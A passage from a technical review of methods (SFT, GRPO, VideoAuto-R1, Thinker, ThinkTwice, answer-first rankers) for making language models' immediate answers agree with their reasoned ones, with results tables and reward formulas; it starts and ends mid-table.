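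| On-policy, first 70% left out | 97.5% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| SFT, nothing left out | 95.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| On-policy, nothing left out | 92.3% | 46.7% | 65.7% | 92.6% |

After SFT, the student was almost as accurate as the reasoning teacher on familiar graphs, using about 68 tokens instead of roughly 6,200. But the skill didn't carry over to harder random graphs, where the student did slightly worse than the untrained model with thinking off. On GSM8K, the student got every problem wrong and kept writing until it reached the token limit.

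When Kalwar and colleagues left out 70%, 50% or 30% of the trace, on-policy training did better than SFT on every test, and its lead was largest on unfamiliar problems. When they left nothing out, SFT did better on all three sets of graphs, including the unfamiliar problems.

SFT also trained the student more heavily than the on-policy runs did. It ran for 30,000 steps of 16 examples each, or at least 48 passes over a training set of at most 10,000 questions. The on-policy runs took 200 steps, with 16 questions per step and eight responses per question, or 25,600 responses in total. SFT's learning rate was also ten times as high. Some of the collapse on GSM8K may therefore come from heavy training on one narrow task, and a shorter SFT run might have done less damage.

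These figures also do not measure agreement. A graph usually has many valid colourings (swapping two colours throughout gives another), so the student and teacher could give different answers that are both correct.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence in the same direction. It studies judge models, which decide whether an AI system's response breaks a set of rules, and compares a model's verdict on 57 rules presented together with its verdicts on the same rules presented one at a time. A model that finds that a response breaks any single rule should also find that it breaks the whole set, but models often failed to do this. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but it found no violation when given that rule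 among the others.

This is consistency across rules, not agreement between an initial and a refined answer, but the training problem is similar because two judgments from the same model ought to match. Liao and colleagues first tried SFT on traces that reached a consistent verdict. These traces were hard to produce because the models were so often inconsistent, and the trained models tended to generalise poorly to new scenarios. Liao and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures.

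Liao and colleagues then used GRPO with a reward for matching the verdict implied by the original model's separate judgments. On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate of Gemma-4-31B fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. As intended, the model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its judgments on individual rules. The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which became more consistent but then almost always reported a violation when it judged the full set. The study gives no figures for SFT, so it's unclear how much better GRPO was.

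### Steps that an immediate answer has no room for

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If one step of a calculation needs the result of another, the model has to do the dependent step in a later layer or at a later token. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 layers of sequential computation before it writes the first token of an immediate answer. Each token of a reasoning trace gives it another pass through all 40 layers, and that pass can use the results already written down.

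A model therefore can't complete a long enough chain of dependent steps in an immediate answer. SFT and reinforcement learning change the model's parameters but not its number of layers, so neither removes the limit. This argument is based on the architecture and doesn't show which practical questions exceed the limit.

Some calculations that look long can be shortened. Suppose each page of a book names the page to turn to next, and we want to know where a reader ends up after 1,024 jumps. Following the jumps one at a time takes 1,024 steps. But combining a table of single jumps with itself gives a table of double jumps, combining that table with itself gives jumps of four, and ten such doublings reach 1,024. A model can also memorise the answers to a limited set of questions. Training can make a large difference in both cases. If neither a shortcut nor memorisation is possible, the model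 needs more layers or more tokens.

Graph colouring shows how hard it is to tell a limit of the model from a failure of training. With the whole reasoning trace left out, on-policy training brought Qwen3-4B to only 11.5% accuracy on familiar graphs and the larger Qwen3-8B to 22.1%. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to move all the reasoning for this task into the parameters. Their SFT result suggests otherwise for familiar graphs, since it brought Qwen3-4B to 88.7% with equally short answers.

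Even the SFT student could do some working within its answer, because it gave the colours one point at a time and could take earlier colours into account when choosing later ones. A one-token answer would not allow this. The GSM8K responses probably included some working too. In a separate run with maths as the training task, on-policy training with the whole trace left out raised Qwen3-4B's score from 86.1% to 91.4% with thinking off, but its responses averaged 302 tokens, much longer than a number.

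Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, had earlier found that success depends on the kind of reasoning involved. "System 2" refers to slow, deliberate methods and "System 1" to immediate responses. The researchers ran several System 2 methods on questions without known answers, kept results that stayed the same across repeated samples, and used SFT to train the model to give those results directly. This worked for methods that rephrase a question before answering it, remove misleading material from a prompt, or break the evaluation of a response into parts, but it failed for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, where the trained model's direct answers remained far less accurate than its answers with a reasoning trace.

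One would expect this pattern if rephrasing a question takes few dependent steps and solving a word problem takes many. It doesn't prove that the maths problems exceed the model's limit, because a different training method might have done better. Kalwar and colleagues note that other early attempts to train reasoning into the parameters could usually match the original accuracy on familiar problems, but that researchers did not test whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar ones.

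If the accuracy of initial answers has a ceiling, so does agreement, because the gap in accuracy between initial and reasoned answers limits how often they can agree. Once the initial answers reach their ceiling, training can narrow that gap only by making the reasoned answers less accurate.

### Where SFT has helped

In Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, an SFT loss is part of a method that improves a model's first attempts. The model attempts a task and receives feedback. If the attempt scored poorly, it writes a reflection on what to change and tries again with that reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection. A further step then trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original question alone:

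loss = −average of [ 1 if the second attempt earned a reward, otherwise 0 ] × log π(second attempt | question)

This method applies the ordinary SFT loss to the model's own successes. It addresses two of the problems with fixed examples. The training data change as the model does, and the better answer becomes the target for the first attempt, so the model is not directly trained to repeat a wrong answer. A mismatch remains because the model wrote the second attempt with the reflection in its context but must learn to produce it without the reflection.

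Shi and colleagues tested the method on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, without telling the model the rules, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. They compared it with GRPO alone and gave both methods about the same amount of training computation per task. The scores for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Task | GRPO alone | Full method | Second attempt without a reflection |
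|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The full method also did better than GRPO on all three tasks with Olmo-3-7B, though its Sokoban score was only 0.20. In the last column, the model was given its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no reflection. This variant did worse than GRPO alone on FrozenLake, so a second attempt doesn't always help.

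The table can't show how much the SFT step contributed, because none of these comparisons removes it. The training curves show that attempts made after a reflection received higher rewards than first attempts throughout training. SFT on the model's own successes may have improved first attempts considerably, but it didn't close the gap. An attempt here is also a whole series of moves or searches, which is quite different from an initial answer.

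The visual persuasion experiments are stronger evidence for SFT, though for a different property. Lee and colleagues had larger models write reasoning for 823 training examples on average. They used seven prompts to elicit different kinds of evidence, including evidence against the label, which gave them roughly 5,700 pieces of reasoning from each larger model. They then used SFT to train smaller models to write the reasoning before the answer.

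To measure reasoning-answer consistency, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each answer could be derived from the reasoning before it. The SFT models scored highest on average, about 9 points above untrained models and 7 points above models trained with GRPO to give correct answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The teacher models were given the correct label before they wrote, so almost every example paired an answer with reasoning that supported it.

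SFT also gave more accurate answers than GRPO. GRPO's balanced accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 69.2% across models when the reward covered the answer and training also updated the reasoning, compared with 72.5% to 75.7% for SFT. Before training, the models called most images persuasive, and their reasoning tended to treat any object related to the message as proof. GRPO probably did worse because on-policy training could only reinforce responses like these, while the teachers' examples showed the models other ways to reason.

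Consistency did not make the answers depend more on the evidence the reasoning cited. Lee and colleagues edited each image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. Confidence fell less often in the SFT models than in the untrained models. An SFT model can therefore learn to write reasoning that fits its answer without using that reasoning to choose the answer. The experiment did not test whether the reasoned answer matched the one the same model would have given directly.

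### When SFT is enough

SFT is most likely to make the two answers agree when the model can answer correctly without reasoning and the questions it receives resemble those in training. The student that coloured familiar graphs met both conditions. A company that sorts the same kind of document every day might meet them too, and would then have little reason to pay for a more complicated method. It should still test the model on less familiar documents, since the student's accuracy on familiar graphs did not reveal its failures elsewhere.

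The training examples should include some that go directly from a question to the right answer and others that reach the same answer through a trace. A model that learns both well will give matching answers, even without a loss term that compares them. This is again an inference from the loss, not an experimental result. This training avoids the copying problem because the context contains no opening answer when the model writes the trace. It works only to the extent that the model learns both ways of answering equally well, which it probably won't on questions that need many steps.

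Fresh examples from the current model help with the mismatch between its own mistakes and those in examples from another source. Collecting these examples, checking them and training on the successful ones is close to reinforcement learning. The main difference is that supervised fine-tuning on successes doesn't lower the probability of failures.

SFT is also useful for questions that the model gets wrong in every sampled response, where GRPO can't start learning. Zhu and colleagues use SFT on teachers' examples for these questions, and reinforcement learning for questions that the model sometimes gets right. They don't train the model on questions that it always gets right.

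## Rewarding both answers for being right

A developer can make a model's initial and reasoned answers agree more often without comparing them, by rewarding each one that matches the known solution. If a question has only one right answer, two right answers must agree. The model gets no extra reward for giving the same wrong answer twice.

The fullest example is VideoAuto-R1, the video model that answers, reasons and answers again. Liu and colleagues released it in January 2026 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

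### Reasoning in earlier video models

Liu and colleagues began by testing three earlier video models that other researchers had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They ran each model in two ways, once with its usual reasoning prompt and once with a request for the answer alone. Each cell gives the direct score and then the reasoned one:

| Model | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA | Tokens |
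|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 64.6 / 64.3 | 59.5 / 59.4 | 51.4 / 52.4 | 42.0 / 34.9 | 18 / 386 |
| Time-R1 | 65.9 / 63.8 | 60.0 / 58.3 | 53.0 / 54.1 | 56.6 / 58.8 | 9 / 138 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 65.7 / 63.9 | 60.1 / 58.2 | 52.3 / 55.7 | 58.5 / 59.9 | 4 / 126 |

(Charades-STA asks when an event happens, and the score measures how far the model's interval overlaps the right one.)

Reasoning made all three models slightly worse on the two general tests, VideoMME and LongVideoBench. In one example, VideoChat-R1 had to identify which of several characters appears first in a video. It correctly chose a girl in green when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it noted that the video opens with hands kneading clay, concluded that the girl in green could not be first, and chose a different girl.

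Reasoning helped on VideoMMMU, mostly with maths and physics questions. In an example from Liu and colleagues about the air pressure at the nose of a model in a wind tunnel, VideoChat-R1 was wrong when it answered directly and right after reasoning. But its reasoning was mistaken. It added the measured pressure difference to atmospheric pressure, got about 102,000 pascals and picked the nearest option, 101,350. That option is right because the air comes to rest at the nose and returns to the pressure of the room. A rule that checks only the answer would reward this trace in full.

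The pattern does not hold for every newer model. On *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a harder video test, thinking mode raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 3.8 points without subtitles and 5.8 points with them, but lowered KimiVL-16B's by 3.3 points in both cases. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes such losses as a kind of visual forgetting and proposes repeating important frames to prevent them.

### The reward for two answers

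VideoAuto-R1 prompts the model to write an initial answer in a box, then a marked block of reasoning, then a refined answer in another box. The model should repeat its initial answer if it judges it to be right and correct it otherwise. If the model can't answer without reasoning, it can write "Let's analyze the problem step by step" in the first box instead of guessing.

Each response then receives the reward

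R = 0.9 × R₁ + 1.1 × R₂ + 1 × F + 0.3 × D

R₁ is 1 if the initial answer is right and 0 otherwise, and R₂ scores the refined answer the same way. F is 1 if the response follows the format exactly. D is 1 if the model declined to guess and its refined answer is right. On questions about when something happens, R₁ and R₂ measure how much each answer overlaps the correct interval, so they can take any value from 0 to 1.

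| Initial answer | Refined answer | 0.9 × R₁ | 1.1 × R₂ | 0.3 × D | Total | Total with format point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Declined | Right | 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Declined | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If both answers had equal weight, a model would get the same reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave the refined answer more weight because a user who waits for the reasoning expects the final answer to be reliable. Deliberately giving a wrong initial answer and then correcting it lowers the total reward from 2.0 to 1.1, so the model has no incentive to do this, though some other rewards do create that incentive.

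The bonus encourages the model to decline only when a guess is unlikely to be right. Suppose a guess would be right with probability p and the refined answer with probability s, whether or not the model guesses. The average reward is 0.9p + 1.1s for guessing and 1.4s for declining, so declining gives a higher average reward when p is less than s/3. If reasoning always leads to the right answer, the model should decline when its guess has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. If reasoning succeeds only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 20%, so the model should guess even when it is picking at random among four options, which gives it a 25% chance.

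### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the model samples four responses to the apples question, all in the right format. The right answer is 9. The last column shows the advantages under an ordinary rule that checks only the refined answer.

| Initial answer | Refined answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage under ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.875 | 1.21 | 0.58 |
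| 27 | 9 | 2.1 | −0.025 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| Declined | 9 | 2.4 | 0.275 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 27 | 27 | 1.0 | −1.125 | −1.55 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 2.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.726. The format point makes no difference here because every response gets it and GRPO subtracts the mean.

The ordinary rule gives the same reward to all three responses that end in 9. The two-answer reward is highest for the response that was right from the start and next highest for the one that gave no initial guess. The response that corrected 27 to 9 scores just below the group's mean, so the update makes the whole response, including the successful correction, very slightly less likely.

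If the other three responses had all given 27 as both answers, the same response would be the best in its group, with an advantage of 1.73. All its tokens share that advantage, so the update would make its initial answer of 27 more likely, along with its correction.

### Training without example traces

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of VideoAuto-R1, one from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from Qwen3-VL-8B. They used GRPO directly on a mix of text, image and video data, sampling 16 responses per question. Except for timing questions, they dropped any question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right in all eight attempts or in none, since such questions would rarely produce a useful advantage. This left 83,000 of about 137,000 examples.

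They had also tried to start with SFT on reasoning traces from an existing video dataset, and it damaged the model:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with reasoning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO with reasoning only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

GRPO recovered little of the loss. Liu and colleagues blame the quality of the traces, and better traces might have helped. SFT on answers alone did not cause a similar loss, and it raised direct accuracy on VideoMMMU to 56.5%.

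Another alternative is to train the model to choose between answering directly and reasoning. Liu and colleagues built a version based on AdaptThink, a method for maths problems. They used average accuracy over eight responses to label each training question as needing reasoning or not, and kept the two labels in roughly equal numbers. The trained model still reasoned on only 1% of VideoMME questions, 0% of MVBench questions and 31% of VideoMMMU questions.

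This model scored 55.7% on VideoMMMU, compared with 58.6% for VideoAuto-R1. It scored 54.8% when it had to reason every time, so its choice of when to reason wasn't the only problem. Other researchers still train models to choose whether to reason. According to *EVAThink* (2026), AdaThinkV weighs the accuracy that reasoning adds against the computation needed to generate it.

### Stopping after a confident initial answer

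VideoAuto-R1 doesn't choose a mode itself. The software lets it write the initial answer and then computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the L tokens in the box:

s = (1/L) × Σ log p(token)

If s is at least log 0.97, the software stops and returns the initial answer. Otherwise the model reasons and then answers again. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.96 has an average log probability of −0.025, which is above log 0.97 (about −0.030), so the software stops. If the model declined to guess, the software sets s to minus infinity so that the model always continues to the reasoning step.

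In one example, the model first chose D on a probability question with a confidence of 0.92, then worked through the calculation and changed its answer to C, which was correct. On a question about roles in a team, it first chose B, the correct answer, with a confidence of 0.94 and chose B again after reasoning, so the reasoning used more computation without improving the answer.

The Qwen2.5-VL version reasoned on 25% of questions in MVBench, which mainly tests perception, and 51% of those in VideoMMMU. Stopping early barely reduced accuracy. On VideoMMMU, the model scored 58.6% with early stopping and 58.7% when it always finished reasoning. With early stopping, it still reasoned on 94% of the VideoMMMU questions where reasoning would have corrected its initial answer.

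VideoAuto-R1 averages 44 tokens, while the model trained to reason every time averages 149. Early stopping explains only part of this difference. VideoAuto-R1 averages 91 tokens when it never stops early, so its reasoning is also shorter than the other model's.

A developer can change the threshold without retraining. Raising it from 0.86 to 0.98 increased the share of VideoMMMU questions answered with reasoning from 29% to 55%, and accuracy from 57.5% to 58.7%. On VideoMME, raising the threshold also increased reasoning but hardly changed accuracy.

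Most other early-exit methods stop the model partway through its reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists several, which rely on signals such as the confidence of trial answers, agreement between successive answers, or the model's internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) stopped the model when a probe on its activations reached 95% confidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this kept 97% of the model's original performance and used 68% fewer tokens.

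Confidence is a less reliable guide on hard maths. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), stopping based on the confidence of a single reasoning step gave an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for full reasoning. A model can also be confident and wrong. *Step-GRPO* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can gradually align confidence with accuracy, because training penalises wrong answers given early on high confidence. VideoAuto-R1's reward contains no term for confidence, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

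### Which answer improved

The reward for a right initial answer improved initial answers on some tests but not others. VideoAuto-R1's initial answers were more accurate than the untrained model's direct answers on MVBench (70.9% against 67.1%), MMVU (69.3% against 66.2%) and VideoMME (67.3% against 66.0%). On VideoMMMU, they were about as accurate (54.6% against 54.7%), so the whole gain on that test came from the refined answers. When the model declines to guess, that presumably counts as a wrong initial answer, which may hide some improvement. Still, the VideoMMMU result would make sense if many of the test's questions need more steps than an immediate answer allows.

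Liu and colleagues also varied the weights and removed the bonus:

| Weights, initial : refined | Bonus for declining | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MVP | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | No | 66.1 | 56.1 | 38.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 : 1.1 | No | 66.0 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 59.1 |
| 0.9 : 1.1 | Yes | 67.3 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| 0.8 : 1.2 | No | 65.8 | 56.9 | 38.1 | 58.7 |
| 0.8 : 1.2 | Yes | 66.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 59.3 |

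(MVP pairs similar videos that have opposite answers to the same question, and a model must get both right.)

The paper concludes that unequal weights work better than equal ones, but the table only partly supports this. Without the bonus, unequal weights raised the scores on VideoMMMU and Charades-STA and lowered them on VideoMME and MVP. The differences are small and could be noise.

The evidence for the bonus is stronger, since adding it raised all eight scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Without it, the model trained with the two-answer reward was no more accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO with reasoning, which scored 66.1% on VideoMME and 56.4% on VideoMMMU. Declining to guess first may help because a wrong guess stays in the text and can mislead the reasoning that follows, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

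They also don't report how often the two answers agree. On VideoMMMU, accuracies of 54.6% and 58.7% are consistent with any agreement rate from 13.3% to 95.9%.

On timing questions, agreement seems to be very high. The initial and refined answers had identical scores on every measure that Liu and colleagues report for two timing tests, and their examples show the model repeating its interval. In one example, the model answered both times that a man is pulled back onto a raft between 42.5 and 58.3 seconds, when this happens between 70 and 73 seconds. Its reasoning described the rescue as if the model had seen it at the earlier time. The reward gave no credit for that answer, but the model still hadn't learned to revise such answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that locating an event takes little deduction, and that the model never had examples of reasoning about timing.

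### A separate reward for each step

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, had earlier addressed the problem of shared advantages by splitting a response into four steps and rewarding each separately. They used PPO, which can keep the reward for one step from affecting the tokens of another. The steps are:

1. **Fast answer.** The model solves a maths problem in at most 1,000 tokens and earns 1 point if it is right. This can include some brief reasoning, so it isn't an initial answer in the strict sense.
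2. **Verification.** The model has up to 6,000 tokens to decide whether its fast answer is right.
3. **Slow answer.** If the fast answer was wrong, the model has another 6,000 tokens to find a better one, which earns 1 point if it is right.
4. **Summary.** If the slow answer is right, the model condenses its solution into at most 1,000 tokens.

The verification reward depends on p, the recent accuracy of the fast answers. Approving a right answer earns 1 − p, and rejecting a wrong one earns p. If p is 0.25, a model that rejected everything would be correct 75% of the time but would earn only 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 on average. Approving everything would earn the same average, while perfect judgement would earn 0.375. The model therefore can't do well by always giving the verdict that is more often correct.

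The summary is meant to feed slow reasoning back into the fast answer. Its reward is

1 if the summary reaches the slow answer, otherwise 0, plus 0.001 × log P(summary | fast-answer prompt)

The logarithm penalises a summary less if the model might plausibly have written it as a fast answer. If a summary has 500 tokens with an average log probability of −0.4, the penalty is 0.2. A very short summary adds up fewer terms and may lose less, which probably explains why the model sometimes wrote almost nothing. Chung and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero for summaries below a minimum length, such as 300 tokens.

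This reward compares two of the model's own answers, but only after the rule has confirmed that the slow answer is right. Its effect on the fast answer is indirect, because the model writes the summary with its slow solution still in the context. Chung and colleagues repeat the original question in the summary prompt, hoping the model will associate the question with the shorter solution. Shi and colleagues' method is more direct because it trains the model to produce its improved attempt from the original question alone.

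Chung and colleagues tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on eight sets of problems, mostly in maths. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary PPO | Thinker, fast answer | Thinker, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 24.9% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.3% | 45.9% | 37.6% | 49.8% |

The fast and final answers ended up with similar accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which initially had little skill at long reasoning. They stayed 12 points apart for the distilled model, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning traces. That model's gap was small on college maths problems (41.4% fast, 42.8% final) and large on AIME 2024 (11.5% fast, 35.6% final). The final answers also had a higher token limit than those from ordinary PPO, which was limited to 8,000 tokens in total.

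Removing the summary step from Qwen2.5-1.5B's training lowered the accuracy of its fast answers from 26.8% to 24.8% but left its final accuracy unchanged. The summary step therefore seems to work as Chung and colleagues intended, though they tested this on only one small model.

They also replaced the distilled model's fast answers with ones from earlier in training. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3% with answers from the untrained model, but only to 49.2% with answers from step 200, which were right just 28.9% of the time. The steps after the fast answer could evidently recover from many wrong answers, as long as the first attempt contained something useful.

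After training, the model must judge its fast answer without being told whether it is right. If it approves the answer, that becomes the final answer, so the two agree automatically. If it rejects the answer, the next prompt labels the answer incorrect, even if it was correct. In training, the slow step followed only wrong answers, so the model was never trained to keep a right answer at that step. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 26.4% for fast answers to 23.7% for final ones. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

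### The same reward for a solution and its revision

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. For each maths problem, the model writes eight solutions, and GRPO updates the model using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then picks one of the eight at random and prompts the model to review and improve it, without indicating whether it is right. The model writes eight revisions, and GRPO updates the model again using the same reward rule.

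GRPO compares solutions only with other solutions, and revisions only with other revisions of the same text. Rewarding a good correction therefore doesn't make the original mistake more likely, whereas in VideoAuto-R1 it can. The first solution already contains a full reasoning trace, so this method doesn't train the model to answer without one.

Jiao and colleagues report the estimated chance that at least one of four sampled answers is right, which is higher than ordinary accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

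| Training | Five tests, first solution | Five tests, revision | AIME, first solution | AIME, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 64.1% | 29.2% | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 62.2% | 67.4% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| ThinkTwice | 65.6% | 71.9% | 44.1% | 60.4% |

ThinkTwice improved both answers but did not narrow the gap between their scores. On AIME, revision added about 16 points both before and after training. Ordinary GRPO narrowed the gap to 10 points, but only because its revisions improved less than its first solutions.

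One test problem is to find a general formula for a long product of fractions. After 100 training steps, the model's first solution worked out the cases n = 1, 2 and 3 and gave 85, which is correct only for n = 3. In its revision, the model cancelled the denominator of each term with the numerator of the term before it and reached the right formula, 8n² + 4n + 1. By step 240, the first solution was also right, and the revision shortened it from 1,222 words to 358.

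This matches what Jiao and colleagues saw. Early in training, revision mostly corrected mistakes. Later, more of the first solutions were right, and the model learned to keep their answers. In the second half of training, the share of right answers that revision made wrong fell to nearly zero on the training problems, while a model trained with ordinary GRPO made more than five times as many right answers wrong as ThinkTwice at its best.

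Some of the corrections may come simply from having more tokens. Each response was limited to 3,000 tokens, and several of the wrong first solutions that Jiao and colleagues show have no final answer. A revision gives the model another 3,000 tokens to finish. They reply that revisions of correct solutions became shorter during training. This is true, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong solutions were merely incomplete.

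The extra training added little time, with 300 steps taking 9.42 hours for ThinkTwice and 9.15 hours for GRPO on the same hardware. ThinkTwice also reached its best results sooner, after 7.2 hours compared with 8.6 for GRPO.

### The need for an answer key

All three methods need a known solution for every training question, but none needs one after training. VideoAuto-R1 compares its answers with a stored option, number or time interval, while Thinker and ThinkTwice use maths problems with known final answers. During training, Thinker also needs the solution to decide which questions go on to the slow step.

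This requirement suits maths, multiple-choice tests and some coding tasks, where a program can check the answer by running the code. It rules out questions without an agreed answer, such as the moral dilemmas that Madur used, and makes training expensive when an expert has to write each solution. A developer without an answer key can reward a model for matching its own reasoned or majority answer, but a wrong answer can then earn the reward.

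## Models that answer first and explain afterwards

Search engines and content filters can't wait for a model to reason, because a search engine has milliseconds to rank its results and a content filter has to decide whether to block a message before anyone reads it. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judges which of two responses is better. The model took 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first.

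Some developers train a model to answer in its first token and write an explanation afterwards. The software that uses the model acts on the first token immediately and can skip the explanation unless somebody wants to check the decision. Reinforcement learning is useful in such a system mainly if it improves the initial answer.

### How a reward reaches the first token

In GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage, so a reward earned later in the response also makes its first token more likely. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats the shared advantage as a limitation of GRPO. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example of the effect in models that reason before they answer. During training, the most likely first token became even more likely, although it was just an opening word and had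 little to do with whether the final answer was right.

A reward can also affect the initial answer because the model uses the same parameters to produce direct and reasoned answers. An update that improves the reasoning may make the direct answers better or worse.

Neither effect has to be strong. Suppose a model writes a label and then an explanation, and earns 1 point if the label is right. The explanation can't change the label, so it can't change the reward either. Every explanation after a right label gets the same positive advantage, whether it is good or bad, and over many samples these updates to the explanation cancel out. Only the update to the label is left. If the model gives the right label with probability p, the average update to the label in a large group is

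√(p/(1 − p)) × ∇ log p

Here ∇ log p is the parameter change that raises log p most steeply. SFT on the same label also uses ∇ log p, with a weight of 1, so for any one question GRPO and SFT push the model in the same direction and differ only in how much the question counts. GRPO's weight is 3 if p is 0.9 and about 0.33 if p is 0.1. (The formula follows from the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1, and ignores clipping and the penalty for drift.) If SFT has already used the same labels, GRPO may add little.

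When the explanation comes first, GRPO can sample several lines of reasoning from the model and reinforce those that lead to the right label, which SFT on fixed examples can't do.

### Scoring search results in one token

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate from 0 to 4 how relevant a page is to a search query. In their example, the query is "Why do plants need light?" and the page is about photosynthesis. The model writes a score of 3, then nine short reasoning steps, then the score of 3 again. Five of the steps end in a boxed conclusion, such as whether the page answers the query directly.

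Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B and 150,000 human-labelled examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote ten explanations for each example. The researchers discarded explanations that conflicted with the human label, had another model choose the best of those left, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Before reinforcement learning, they had the SFT model answer each question eight times and dropped the questions it never got right. Training then went through three stages, in which the share of hard questions (one right answer in eight) rose from 40% to 66%. The reward was

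R = format × match × logic × (0.72 × result + 0.28 × reasoning)

The first three terms are each 1 or 0. The match term is 1 if the initial and final scores are the same. The logic term is 1 if the boxed conclusions imply a score that equals both the model's score and the human label. A response that passes every check earns 1 point, so the initial and final scores must be both the same and correct to earn it.

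The result term includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's score and the right one. As written, this penalty never applies, because a wrong score has already failed the logic check. Rating a page 2 when the right score is 3 therefore lowers the reward as much as rating it 0.

Checking the explanation also makes the signal on the initial score weaker. Suppose the right score is 3 and the model samples these four responses:

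| Initial and final score | Score the steps imply | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the initial score counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

The second response opens with the right score, but the update makes that score less likely because the steps after it were wrong. On average, an opening 3 gets an advantage of 0.58 here, compared with 1 under a rule that checks only the opening score.

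Zhang and colleagues strengthen the signal by multiplying the advantage by 10 at the initial score and the five boxed conclusions, and by 5 at the final score. If each of these is a single token in a 300-token response, the initial score's share of the total weight rises from 0.3% to about 2.8%.

### Mode balancing

Zhang and colleagues rank pages by the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one as its first token, rather than by the most likely score alone. A page with a 60% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 3 gets 2.4, so it ranks above a page with a 90% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 3, which gets 2.1. Reinforcement learning tends to push the model towards whichever score earns the most reward. Both pages might then end up with a nearly 100% chance of a 2, and their averages could be too close to rank one above the other.

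Zhang and colleagues explain this with two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. SFT reduces the version weighted by the training data, which becomes very large if the examples contain something that the model considers almost impossible. Reinforcement learning, in an idealised form, reduces the version weighted by the model's own probabilities, so the model can ignore a rare but valid response at little cost. Their remedy, mode balancing, is to train on both losses at once:

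loss = α × GRPO loss + γ × SFT loss

Over the three stages, α rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and γ falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

The test set had 14,625 examples from ordinary search traffic and 3,881 with rare queries. Accuracy is how often a model gives the exact score, and ordering is the share of page pairs it ranks correctly. The 72B model, which writes only a score, was trained on 15 million general examples and then on the same 150,000 examples.

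| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Ordering, ordinary | Accuracy, rare | Ordering, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
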